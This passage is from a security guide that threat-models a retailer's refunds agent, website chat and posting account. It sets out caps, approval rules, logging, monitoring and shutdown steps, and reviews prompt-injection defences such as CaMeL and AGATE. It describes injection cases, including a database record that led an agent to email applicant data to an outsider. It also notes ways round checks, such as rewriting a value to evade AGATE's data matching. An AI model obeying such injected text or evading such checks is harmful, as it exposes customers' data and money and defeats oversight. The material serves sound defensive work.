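Putting people first is a moral choice that the retailer cannot derive from a formula. The table assumes an average refund of €80, four successful false claims a day and three successful injections a month at €500 each. It also assumes that, of the customers who receive a false promise, a quarter claim €40.

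| Rank | System | Threat | Estimated frequency | Average monthly loss | Worst case before someone stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Website chat | A customer in danger gets sales talk or bad advice | 0.7 a year | Not priced | Death or serious injury |
| 2 | Posting account | It says that a recalled heater is safe | 0.5 a year | Not priced | A fatal fire |
| 3 | Website chat | A stranger obtains a customer's address or purchases | 6 a year | Not priced | Exposure of every order the chat can read |
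| 4 | Posting account | It abuses people or falsely accuses someone | 0.5 a year | Not priced | About 200 harmful replies in 16 hours |
| 5 | Refunds agent | A thief uses its payment key | Once in 20 years | €2,500 | €600,000 in two hours |
| 6 | Refunds agent | A false complaint or hidden instruction triggers a refund | 4 false claims a day, 3 injections a month | €11,100 | €42,000 in two hours |
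| 7 | Refunds agent | A fault pays a whole day's refunds twice | Once in two years | €1,300 | €32,000 in a day |
| 8 | Refunds agent | It rejects honest claims | 2 a day | €4,800, lost by customers | €8,000 a day, if it rejects 100 claims |
| 9 | Website chat | A program uses it for unrelated work | One day a month | €2,600 | €7,800 over a long weekend |
| 10 | Website chat | It makes a false promise | 2 a day | €600 | €14,000, if a returns page is wrong for a week |
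| 11 | Posting account and refunds agent | A joke leads to a refund | Once a week | €340 | €3,200, if 40 people repeat the joke |
| 12 | Posting account | It gets into a loop with another account | One day a month | €22 | €65 over a long weekend |

The team should focus further testing on estimates that could change the ranking of threats. If the chat made six false promises a day instead of two, the average loss would rise to €1,800 a month, but the threat would stay in tenth place. Limits can change the ranking much more. If a cap of €5,000 a day worked and a theft were stopped the same day, the expected loss from the stolen key would fall to €21 a month, and that threat would drop from fifth place to last.

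## Setting limits and deciding which actions need a person

The retailer needs a limit for each priority threat that holds even if the model follows a stranger's instruction or misreads a ticket. Filters, model training and instructions in the system prompt can't guarantee that.

### From a threat to a limit

The analyst should consider seven kinds of limit, in this order:

1. Remove the tool. Ordinary software could send a standard confirmation after each refund, so the refunds agent doesn't need to write e-mails. Without its e-mail tool, three of the map's eleven pairs of input and action disappear.
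2. Narrow the tool. The refund tool could accept an item on an order and a reason from a fixed list, and the payment software could work out the amount from the price paid.
3. Bind the tool to the verified requester's rights. The software accepts a refund only for an order that belongs to the customer who signed in to ask for it.
4. Cap value and rate.
5. Restrict destinations. Refunds go only to the card that paid, and transcripts only to the address on the account.
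6. Delay the action or make it reversible. The payment software could hold each refund for a day so that staff can cancel it, though honest customers would also wait.
7. Require a person's approval.

Leaving a tool out of the system prevents its misuse, but an approval step can fail when the reviewer is tired or rushed. Approval therefore comes last, for whatever risk the other limits leave.

Caps have to leave room for legitimate refunds, and the €5,000 daily cap considered earlier is too low for requests that total €32,000 a day. Suppose 32 of the 400 daily requests exceed €100 and average €300. If staff approve those, the agent pays the other 368 on its own, which comes to about €22,400 a day. The payment software could then cap unapproved refunds at €2,500 in any hour and €25,000 in any 24 hours, across all keys combined. A thief with the payment key could take about €5,000 in two hours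 instead of €600,000, and about €50,000 over a 36-hour weekend instead of €10.8 million. The daily cap is only 12% above normal use, so staff would have to raise it before the January returns.

For the eight highest-ranked threats, the retailer might choose these limits:

| Threat | Limit outside the model | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A customer in danger gets sales talk or bad advice | Software shows an approved message instead of the model's draft | Messages the detector misses |
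| The posting account says a recalled heater is safe | Software replaces any reply about a recalled product with a link to the recall notice | Customers who don't name the product |
| A stranger obtains a customer's data | The database returns only the signed-in customer's orders | A stranger who has her password |
| The posting account abuses or accuses someone | The account can only choose from approved replies | A harmless reply in the wrong place |
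| A thief uses the payment key | Hourly and daily caps, and no refund above €100 without a separate approval record | About €5,000 in two hours |
| A false complaint or hidden instruction triggers a refund | The order must belong to the requester, and the money returns to the original card | Customers who lie about small orders |
| A fault pays refunds twice | The payment software rejects a second refund for the same item | Staff must handle genuine exceptions |
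| The agent rejects honest claims | The agent can pay a claim or pass it to staff, but can't reject it | More work for staff |

Testers can check these limits without fooling the model first. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a test in which the researchers inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the attacker completely controlled the model. The retailer can do the same in its test copy, and any bad call that succeeds reveals a missing limit.

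### Rights that follow the requester

David C recommends a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant that reads e-mail from strangers should therefore have only the tools its operator would give a stranger.

Under this rule, a refunds agent that reads a ticket based on a public post has the rights of an anonymous member of the public, who can't look up an order or issue a refund. The ticket is then useless, so the retailer may as well stop the posting account from opening tickets and have it link to the claims form. A public post, such as the customer's joke about the rainy summer, can then no longer trigger a refund. But people with real complaints have to sign in and fill in a form, and some won't bother.

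A signed-in customer's ticket is harder because she may see her own orders and ask for a refund but has no right to grant herself one. Read literally, the rule would remove the refund tool for her ticket too. The retailer can keep the process automatic by moving the decision out of the model. The agent submits a claim with the customer's rights, just as she could on the website, and the payment software pays if fixed conditions hold. For a returned coat, the warehouse must have scanned it. For a broken lamp, the total must be no more than €100 and the customer must have made no more than two damage claims that year. An instruction hidden in her delivery note can then obtain only what she could have obtained by asking.

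Software has to record which account each ticket came from, because a model could copy a false name from the ticket's text. Each ticket also needs its own session, or one customer's words could influence another's claim. If a session includes text from two parties, such as a customer and a courier, the agent should keep only the rights that both have.

### Fixing the plan before reading the data

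CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, applies a similar idea to agents with more varied tasks. It builds on a pattern that Willison proposed in April 2023, in which one model has the tools and another reads the untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to find Bob's e-mail address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting:

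1. A privileged model receives the employee's request but no outside text. It writes a short program that reads the channel, finds the address and sends the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. To find the address, the interpreter gives the channel's messages to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and has to return its answer in a set form, here an e-mail address.
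4. The interpreter stores the address with tags that record where it came from and who may read it. The privileged model never sees the address.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call. The policy is a short function that somebody wrote in advance.

Hidden text in the channel can't add a step, because the plan already exists when the quarantined model reads the messages. It can still make that model return an attacker's address. A policy can block messages to any address that came from an untrusted source, but then the employee's honest request fails too.

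Every task for the retailer's refunds agent starts with a customer's ticket, not a request from a trusted employee. But the right plan is nearly the same for every ticket, so a programmer can write it once. The model then only reads the ticket and picks a reason from the list. For an agent with a single job, this is simpler than CaMeL and gives much of the same protection.

### What reruns of CaMeL found

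Several teams have rerun CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, travel and chat, plus injected attacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) divided the benchmark's tools among several agents and tested five models without any policies. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded against undefended agents and 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL. For GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL. The researchers say this may reflect the attacks in the benchmark rather than immunity to stronger, adaptive ones.

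Three other reruns show the cost in unfinished work:

| Rerun | Setup | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* (2026) | Full benchmark, adapted version of CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 29.9% |
| *AgentSys* (2026) | AgentDojo | 0% | 29.97% |
| *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) | Banking tasks, GPT-5.2, policies off | 1 of 240 | 66.7% |
| *The LLMbda Calculus* | Banking tasks, GPT-5.2, policies on | 0 of 231 | 37.5% |

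All three come from researchers presenting a rival system, so they had little reason to tune CaMeL well. Still, the low completion rates are hard to dismiss. In the banking tasks, turning on the policies nearly halved the number of completed tasks, though only one attack had succeeded without them. Sequeira and Iqbal cite another benchmark, AgentDyn, on which CaMeL completed none of the open-ended tasks.

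CaMeL reduces task success less with better models. On a separate set of professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. They also had to describe the format of every tool's results in advance, because the privileged model writes its program before receiving any results.

CaMeL leaves several gaps that matter to the retailer:

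- It trusts the user. In customer chat, the user may be the attacker.
- It doesn't establish whether data is true. A false report of a broken lamp can lead to a refund through a plan that already includes one.
- It checks one call at a time, so it can't naturally express a rule that every ticket must end in a payment or a hand-over to staff. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before any tool runs.
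- Its protection can fail when a plan needs another attempt. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, the retry loop sits outside the checked interpreter, so error messages influenced by untrusted data can affect the next plan.
- Protecting each agent separately doesn't protect a group of them.

Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated the last gap with three agents, each running CaMeL. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, but a database record contained an instruction to e-mail the data to an outsider. The first two agents handled the record as data. The summary then became part of a message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request and sent the e-mail.

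The retailer's tickets could fail in the same way. To prevent this, the researchers give agents separate channels for trusted instructions and untrusted data, and no attack in their benchmark succeeded against this design. A ticket can likewise have one field that only software fills in and another, for the customer's words, that is never passed to the model choosing the actions.

### What the design patterns give up

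CaMeL is one of a family of designs. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six, based on the principle that untrusted input must not be able to trigger a consequential action once an agent has read it. Each gives up some of the freedom that makes agents useful:

| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
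| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Requests nobody foresaw, and answers that depend on the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading outside data | Changing course after learning something new |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that need several documents read together |
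| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the data, and the model with tools handles the results unseen | Plans that depend on understanding the content |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program first, as in CaMeL | The same flexibility, plus work to describe every tool |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Details and tone from that message |

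Only the action selector keeps outside data from influencing both the choice of action and its contents. With a fixed plan, a hostile calendar entry can't make the agent send an extra e-mail, but it can change the text of the e-mail the user asked for. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defences, points out that a planner that sees only the user's request can't handle tasks whose next step depends on what the agent finds. Issuing a refund rarely requires the agent to change its plan, but investigating why a supplier's deliveries are late probably does.

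### Tracking where data came from

Some newer systems let the agent plan as it goes and instead check where each call's authority and data came from. In AGATE, by Zhang and colleagues, text in a document can never count as an approval. Approval comes through the host software and covers one exact call. If the amount or recipient changes, the agent needs a new approval.

AGATE recognises data partly by matching copied fragments, so an agent can get past the check by rewriting a value. The matching also causes mistaken refusals, which occurred in six of eleven harmless file-processing scenarios.

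Sequeira and Iqbal's Agent-Sentry learns an agent's normal patterns from earlier runs. It blocked 94.3% of otherwise successful injections and allowed 95.1% of ordinary runs. At that rate, it would wrongly stop about 20 of the retailer's 400 daily refunds. A language model decides the cases that the other checks can't settle, so Agent-Sentry isn't a fully deterministic limit. It also doesn't cover attacks that only change what the agent writes, such as those that make it produce a false summary, because these involve no tool call to block.

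Operators also need a place in the agent's software to attach such checks. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines hooks, points at which outside software can apply a policy while the agent runs, so that the same rules work in different agent frameworks. Fogel (2026), whose company helped to found the standard, dates version 0.1.0 to 27 May 2026, and OWASP announced in September that the standard had joined the GenAI Security Project. Microsoft's separate Agent Control Specification has the same initials, so a buyer should ask which one a product supports.

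Neither can determine what a refund limit should be. A hook checks only the calls that pass through it, so the payment software still needs its own limits in case a thief calls it directly.

### When the output itself is the harm

Blocking tool calls does little for a posting account, where publishing a sentence is the harmful action. The retailer has four ways to limit what its systems write:

- Fixed templates. The model chooses from replies that staff have approved. *The LLMbda Calculus* calculates that untrusted text choosing among *n* options can pass on at most log₂ *n* bits. With 40 templates that is about 5.3 bits, enough to pick the wrong reply but not to compose an insult. Every template must be harmless under any post, which excludes "Glad you agree!" At 300 replies a day, each one would appear seven or eight times, and regular readers would notice.
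- Quoted text. Staff have to keep the chat's approved passages current, because one wrong passage misleads everyone who asks.
- Topic limits. Software blocks subjects outside the shop's business. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who use a furniture shop as their example, note that someone can get past a yes-or-no classifier by putting a furniture question and an unrelated one in the same message. A stricter version accepts only messages similar to a list of expected requests, but turns away honest customers whose requests nobody thought of.
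- Delayed publication. The account publishes about 12.5 replies an hour, so a 15-minute delay holds back about three at any time. If staff learn of a fault only from published replies, the delay saves just those three. It helps much more if someone reads the drafts while they wait, but an answer about today's closing time may then arrive too late.

Context minimisation can also protect against false promises. Suppose a customer asks for the price of a sofa and tries to talk the model into a discount. The system turns her request into a database query, deletes her message, and has a model write the reply from the query result alone, so that model never sees her attempt to get a discount. It also won't know that she has asked twice already, so the reply may seem rude.

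The retailer should use templates for public replies, because strangers choose the subject and everyone can see the result. The chat can answer freely about colours and sizes, where mistakes do little harm, and quote approved text about rules and money.

### What a person must approve

ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies recommend sorting an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They add that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. If the agent decided, a ticket that misled it about a refund could also lead it to classify the refund as routine and skip approval.

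Value alone is a poor guide, since a false accusation may cost the retailer nothing at first. The retailer should also ask who would be harmed, and be strictest when it is someone who never chose to deal with the shop:

| Action | Can the retailer undo it? | Who could be harmed | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds of up to €100 per order | Partly | The retailer | Automatic, within the caps |
| Refunds above €100 per order | Partly | The retailer | One person approves |
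| Rejecting a claim | Yes, unless the customer gives up | The customer | One person decides |
| A public reply about a private person | No | A stranger | Staff write it, or nobody replies |
| Changing a prompt, permission or cap | Usually, but not its effects | Anyone the system deals with | Two people approve |
| Deleting logs | No | Anyone who needs the evidence | One person approves |

The €100 threshold has to apply to the total for an order, or the agent could split a large refund into several small ones.

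If 8% of the 400 daily refunds exceed €100, staff have 32 to review, which takes 96 minutes a day at three minutes each. Reviewing all 400 would take 20 hours. If the agent would otherwise reject 20 claims a day, passing those to staff adds another hour. If nobody reviews refunds at weekends, staff have 96 refunds over €100 to review on Monday, which takes almost five hours.

A refund that nobody has reviewed should stay unpaid, and the customer should get a message explaining the delay. If the software paid automatically after a set time, an attacker could file enough large claims to keep reviewers busy until the deadline passed. A limit on open claims per customer would make that harder.

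### Reviewers who approve by habit

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. They argue this without measuring it, but the retailer's numbers make it plausible. Suppose the 960 requests reviewed each month include three injected refunds of €500 and ten false claims of €300. Reviewers would see about 73 proper requests for every bad one, and approving everything would be right almost 99% of the time.

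Review can still be worth paying for. The bad requests would cost €4,500 a month, or €150 a day. If a reviewer costs €25 an hour, the 96 minutes of daily review cost €40, so review pays for itself if it prevents more than about 27% of the losses. But nobody should rely on a check like that to prevent a death or a ruinous payment. The threat model should include approval as a check that sometimes fails, and the caps should stay in place behind it.

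The retailer can measure how often reviewers miss false claims by planting 20 a month on dummy orders that can't pay out. If reviewers catch 18, their true catch rate is probably between 68% and 99%, so several months of results give a better estimate than one. The planted claims may also keep reviewers alert by making bad requests more common.

The agent's summary is weak evidence for the reviewer, because the text that misled the agent may also have shaped the summary. The reviewer's screen should show the customer's own words, the order, the courier's record and earlier claims. It should have no button that approves everything at once. Each approval should cover only the exact refund on the screen, as in AGATE, so that nobody can change the amount afterwards.

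### When not to deploy without review

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and advise organisations to consider first whether they could simplify or drop the task. Until standards and tests mature, they recommend putting resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. Their advice is cautious partly because it covers critical infrastructure and defence as well as industry.

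The case for wider use is that risk depends more on the action and its limits than on the subject. A refund of up to €100, paid to the original card and under an hourly cap, can do less damage than a chatbot that can only talk but has no limits. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that agents built for one purpose can be both useful and resistant to prompt injection, though they doubt that general-purpose agents can be both on current models. Human review also makes customers wait longer, and tired clerks make mistakes. The agencies themselves recommend giving an agent more independence in stages, which only makes sense if good results can justify a wider role.

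The retailer can follow most of the agencies' advice by judging each action's risk after setting its limits. Small refunds then count as low-risk. Order records are still sensitive, so the refunds agent should receive the items, prices and delivery status but no names or addresses.

An operator should not let a system act without prior review if any of these is true:

- One wrong output could seriously injure someone, and no software outside the model would reliably stop it.
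- The largest possible loss, with tested limits in place, is more than the operator can afford.
- The action can do lasting harm to someone who never chose to deal with the system.
- The action depends on who is asking, and the operator can't verify that.
- Nobody could stop the system during some of the hours it runs.

By these tests, the posting account shouldn't write its own replies, and the chat shouldn't improvise advice about poisoning. The refunds agent can pay small claims by itself if someone is on call to stop it. But with a fixed plan and a list of reasons, the model only has to read the ticket, and the retailer should check whether a web form with a drop-down menu would work as well.

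## Detecting failures, stopping the system and updating the threat model

Even with tested limits, a failure keeps doing harm until somebody notices it and stops the system.

### How long failures go unnoticed

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 failures in a personal-assistant agent that runs about 40 scheduled jobs. The failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days, and a person reading the agent's output found roughly 70% of them. The system's 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks kept passing during most of the incidents. In one case, error messages leaked into a model's input, and the model produced a report on a crisis at Hugging Face that never happened. Wu runs the system and studied only failures that had escaped notice for a time, so the figures don't show how common such failures are elsewhere.

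*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classed 19 of 36 public incidents as silent, meaning that people learned of them weeks to months later through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The paper defines AI loosely enough to include the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software, so the share is only a rough guide to how often language-model failures are silent.

Ordinary monitoring looks for crashes, error codes and slow responses. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the software that serves models, describes silent failures that return a normal success code and pass every health check. A chat answer that gives the wrong returns period would also return a success code and pass those checks.

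Wu's most productive check was reading the output as a user would for 30 minutes a week. If someone at the retailer read 30 random conversations a week, they would have a 96% chance of seeing a fault that affects a tenth of conversations (1 − 0.9^30), but only a 3% chance of seeing one that affects two in 2,000. To find rare faults, the retailer needs logs, alerts and an easy way for customers to complain.

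### What to log

For every action, an investigator should be able to answer five questions. For the customer's broken €80 lamp, the log would contain:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who asked? | Her account number and how the website verified it |
| What did the model read? | Her message, the order fields, and the versions of the model, system prompt and policy pages |
| What did the model request? | The exact call, with the order, item and reason |
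| What allowed it? | The rule that the claim satisfied, or the employee who approved it |
| What happened? | The payment company's reference, the amount and the time |

The website's server should give each request a number that every later system copies. The harness and the payment software should write the log entries, since ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs. They also recommend independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs. The retailer can compare the payment company's refunds with its own claim records every few minutes, and a refund with no matching claim suggests a stolen key.

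David C suggests that operators may need to log the model's full input and output. For the chat, that means storing 2,000 conversations a day, some of them about illness, debt or a death. The agencies warn that the sensitive information an agent system gathers makes it an attractive target, and a full log adds another copy of that information. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it.

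The retailer can keep two logs. An action log holds account numbers, calls, amounts and results, but no free text, and the retailer keeps it for two years. A content log holds the conversations, without card numbers or passwords. Few employees can open it. Software records each time they do, and deletes each conversation after six months unless it concerns an open dispute. A shorter period would protect privacy better, but Jake Moffatt's dispute with Air Canada was still going on almost three months after the chat, so an operator that deleted chats after 30 days would have had nothing to compare with his screenshot.

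### Signals worth an alert

Some signals justify waking somebody, and others can wait until morning:

| System | Wake someone | Check in the morning |
|---|---|---|
| Posting account | A post with no matching entry in the log, or more than 40 replies in an hour | One template makes up a quarter of all replies, or complaints rise |
| Website chat | One visitor fails to open several people's orders, or half the day's budget goes in an hour | Many customers suddenly ask about the same rule, or quote one that staff don't recognise |
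| Refunds agent | A refund with no matching claim, a run of rejected calls, or the hourly cap reached | Several claims share a photo, or more customers dispute decisions |

Rejected calls are worth monitoring even though they do no harm themselves. David C expects that an attacker will usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may reveal it early. An attacker who practised on a private copy of the model would leave no such trace.

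A sudden stop in replies should also trigger an alert. For 13 hours, the harness in Wu's system removed all the text from every reply before it reached the user, even though each component worked as designed. The retailer should therefore count the replies people receive rather than those the model generates.

Alarms can fail too. During a nine-hour outage in the same system, three alarms reached nobody, partly because a quiet-hours filter also silenced the emergency channel. Wu concluded that an alert must not travel through the system it reports on. Staff should also test each alarm by deliberately causing the fault it is meant to detect in the test copy, because 67 of Wu's checks had been running empty code for months.

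Automated monitoring produces many false alarms when the failure it looks for is rare. Suppose a second model reads all 2,000 daily conversations to find the two that contain a false promise. If it catches 90% of false promises and wrongly flags 2% of the other conversations, it raises about 42 alerts a day, and 40 of them are false. Staff will probably stop reading the alerts carefully. Partnership on AI warns that poorly calibrated monitoring can overwhelm operators or miss critical failures, and that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents.

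A second model used as a monitor reads the same untrusted content as the first, so it may make the same mistakes. Wu's system used a model to review the previous day's output. The reviewer found real faults, including an invented claim, but it had bugs too and once reported text as missing when it was there. The retailer can let such a monitor raise an alert or hold one reply, but never approve a payment or cancel another alarm.

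### Stopping the system

The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, asks organisations whether anyone would be paged within the hour if a slow attack began at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. At the retailer, one employee is always on call and can stop any system without asking a manager, but restarting it takes two people. A mistaken stop usually does little harm, since 12 hours without the refunds agent delays about 200 requests.

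Each system also needs a named owner who is responsible for its failures. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports on a Wharton School survey of more than 1,000 business leaders. About a quarter blamed the employee using the AI, a quarter blamed that employee's manager, and a similar share blamed the risk team. A company that hasn't named an owner before an incident may spend hours arguing about who is responsible.

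The employee on call follows these steps:

1. Stop publishing, and set the payment and mail software to hold every request.
2. Freeze the queues and scheduled jobs, then withdraw the system's credentials, including any copies that suppliers hold.
3. Save the logs and memory, then stop the model and its harness.
4. Try the old credentials, and watch the payment and posting records for new activity.

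The employee should stop publishing and payments first, because they do the harm and a switch can stop them in seconds. If a thief has the key to the social media account, however, the employee must withdraw that key first, since the thief can post without the retailer's software. Withdrawing all the credentials can take much longer, and SANS recommends timing it in practice rather than on paper.

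*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), which discusses how to shut down agents under test, warns that stopping an agent may trigger further activity. If another program starts work when the agent's regular signal disappears, staff have to disable that program before stopping the agent.

Meanwhile, the chat window shows a fixed page with emergency numbers, the claims form and the support team's opening hours. Reviewing all of a day's refund requests would take five clerks four hours each, so the retailer should decide in advance who will do it. In a survey by the communications company Sinch, reported in IT Brew's *AI customer communications agents have a governance problem*, 35% of executives said an agent failure had increased human staff's workload.

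Staff should hold queued work rather than delete it, because most of it comes from honest customers. Before restarting, they review anything that arrived during the failure and compare every claim with the payment record, so that nobody receives a second refund. They then release the rest in small batches.

### What a stopped model leaves running

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source agent frameworks and found that actions from a cancelled run could still take effect. The problem extends beyond the frameworks because agents hand work to other systems. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe an agent that puts a message in a queue and reserves something with an outside provider. Even after staff cancel the task, withdraw the agent's token and see its process end, another program can still pick up the message and complete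 the reservation.

At the retailer, each of these steps would leave something active:

| What staff do | What can still act |
|---|---|
| Stop the model | Its keys, scheduled jobs and queued claims |
| Cancel a refund task | A payment that the payment company has already accepted |
| Withdraw the agent's key | Other keys created with it, and jobs that no longer check it |
| Clear the queue | A supplier's program that retries failed requests |
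| Restart with a clean prompt | False notes in memory or in refund records |

Zhu and Wang propose withdrawing the authority centrally and also blocking its use at every service that could act on it. In their small set of simulated tests, a job scheduled earlier still took effect when the controller only cancelled the task or only withdrew the authority, but not when the receiving service had its own block. They also separate "stopped", "not stopped" and "unknown", and never treat an unknown result as stopped just because time has passed. If the courier company can't confirm that it has cancelled a job, the retailer should record the job as unknown and keep checking.

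Stopping the system depends on a list of everything the agent has started, recorded while it was running. Without that list, operators could revoke every key that might be relevant, but this is crude and could also stop healthy systems that share those keys.

### Repairing the damage

When the agent posts a false public reply, staff save the reply and its thread, remove the reply if it is harmful, and post a correction where the same people will see it. When correcting refunds, they use the payment company's records rather than the agent's notes. They should pay customers whose claims the agent wrongly delayed before trying to recover money from customers it overpaid. The retailer may decide not to pursue small overpayments to people who did nothing wrong.

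Memory is harder to repair. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave five agent-memory systems an old policy, marked as revoked, and its replacement. None of the systems enforced the revocation by default, and agents acted on the old policy. Deleting a record may not be enough. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) notes that a running session can keep summaries, plans and cached text based on the deleted record. *OBLIVION* (2026) found similar traces in transcripts, cached files and stored memory entries. The retailer should end all sessions, restore memory from a copy made before the first error, rebuild the search index, and repeat the question that produced the bad answer.

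The action log shows whom to contact. Staff should write each message, explaining what happened, what the customer needs to do and how to reach a person. If personal data has leaked, the GDPR generally gives the retailer 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to notify the regulator, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The retailer must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high.

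Staff then have to find the causes. Wu separates what started a failure, what spread it and what hid it. Suppose an employee types 60 days instead of 30 on the returns page, the chat repeats it to every customer, and nobody compares the answers with the policy. Correcting the page removes only the first cause, so another typing mistake would have the same result.

### Changes that reopen the threat model

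| Change | Example at the retailer | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The chat can change an address | The map, the worst case and the limits |
| Data source | The chat begins reading product reviews | Who can write them and what they can reach |
| Model version | The supplier replaces the model | Results on ordinary and hostile tests |
| Prompt | A manager changes the returns period | Other readings, and the date the change ends |
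| Supplier | A courier company connects its booking tool | Which credentials it holds and who can withdraw them |
| Audience | The shop starts selling in another country | Laws, languages and emergency numbers |
| Incident at another operator | A similar chatbot leaks transcripts | Whether the retailer has the same path |

Release software can enforce much of this by rejecting any change that doesn't name a reviewed version of the threat model. It won't detect a supplier that updates its model without notice, so the retailer should also run a fixed set of questions every day and compare the answers.

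Operators can learn from incidents at other organisations. On 24 July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded to the Hugging Face break-in by renewing its advice to monitor agents, keep a way to halt them and make their actions reversible where necessary. Entrepreneur repeats a more ordinary case from an executive at Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software. He says a US retailer sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours because of a faulty prompt. Nobody has named the retailer, but any shop can check whether its own mail software would have stopped after the first hundred messages.

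Learning from incidents mostly prevents the same failures from recurring. Wu reviewed 15 of the failures and found that the checks already in place before them would have fully caught none, while the checks added afterwards would have at least partly blocked 13 from happening again. The retailer should therefore also repeat the whole analysis every few months, even if nothing has gone wrong.

A company may record more incidents because it has become better at detecting them, even if the system isn't getting worse. In Sinch's survey, 74% of companies had withdrawn or cancelled a customer communication agent after a governance failure, compared with 81% of those that called their safeguards fully mature. Sinch suspects that these companies detect more problems. The retailer should record how long each failure went unnoticed as well as how many it found.

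### Letting the chat change delivery addresses

Suppose 60 customers a day ask the chat to send an order to a different address, and the retailer decides to give the chat a tool for this. The retailer has about 3,000 orders waiting to leave the warehouse, worth €80 each on average.

The tool adds an arrow from the chat to the address field, and from there to the warehouse and the courier. The limits chosen earlier had reduced the map's eleven pairs of input and action to seven. The tool adds two more, because a chat message or a delivery note could now influence where a parcel goes. Checking against Meta's Rule of Two would not reveal this, because the chat already failed that check.

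The rule that refunds go back to the original card wouldn't stop a thief who gets into a customer's account from having her coat sent to his own address. Anyone who took over the chat's server could redirect all €240,000 of goods awaiting delivery.

The retailer can remove the model from the most dangerous step. The model only opens a form, and the customer types the new address into it. Ordinary software checks that the order is hers and hasn't left the warehouse, sends a code to the e-mail address on her account, and changes only that order. It repeats these checks for every request. The form shows no saved addresses, so a former partner who knows her password can't use it to find her.

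| Threat | Limit | First sign |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses stolen passwords to redirect parcels | A code by e-mail, staff approval above €100, and no more than 10 changes an hour in total | Several customers' parcels go to one address |
| Hidden text tells the chat to redirect a parcel | The model can't fill in or submit the form | A change with no matching form entry |
| A customer with two orders changes the wrong one | The form shows the items and asks her to confirm | She reverses the change within minutes |
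| The chat confirms a change after the warehouse has printed the label | Warehouse software writes the confirmation | The label and the order record differ |
| A customer redirects a parcel and then says it never arrived | Staff decide every such claim | Repeated claims on redirected orders |

If the warehouse software enforces the cap and the approval rule, an attacker could redirect at most €2,000 of goods in two hours. Someone with the customer's password and access to her mailbox can still redirect a small order, so the software should also send a text message to her phone.

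The stop procedure needs a new step, because withdrawing a key won't bring back a parcel already on a van. The warehouse must be able to hold every parcel whose address changed that day, and the on-call employee needs the courier's night number. The log has to keep the old address until the parcel arrives so that staff can restore it, but software can delete it after that.

Before the tool goes live, testers should try to redirect another customer's order, an order that has already left, and eleven orders within an hour. If the software accepts any of these attempts in full, the tool stays off. For the tool's first two weeks, staff could approve all 60 changes a day, which would take about an hour at one minute each.
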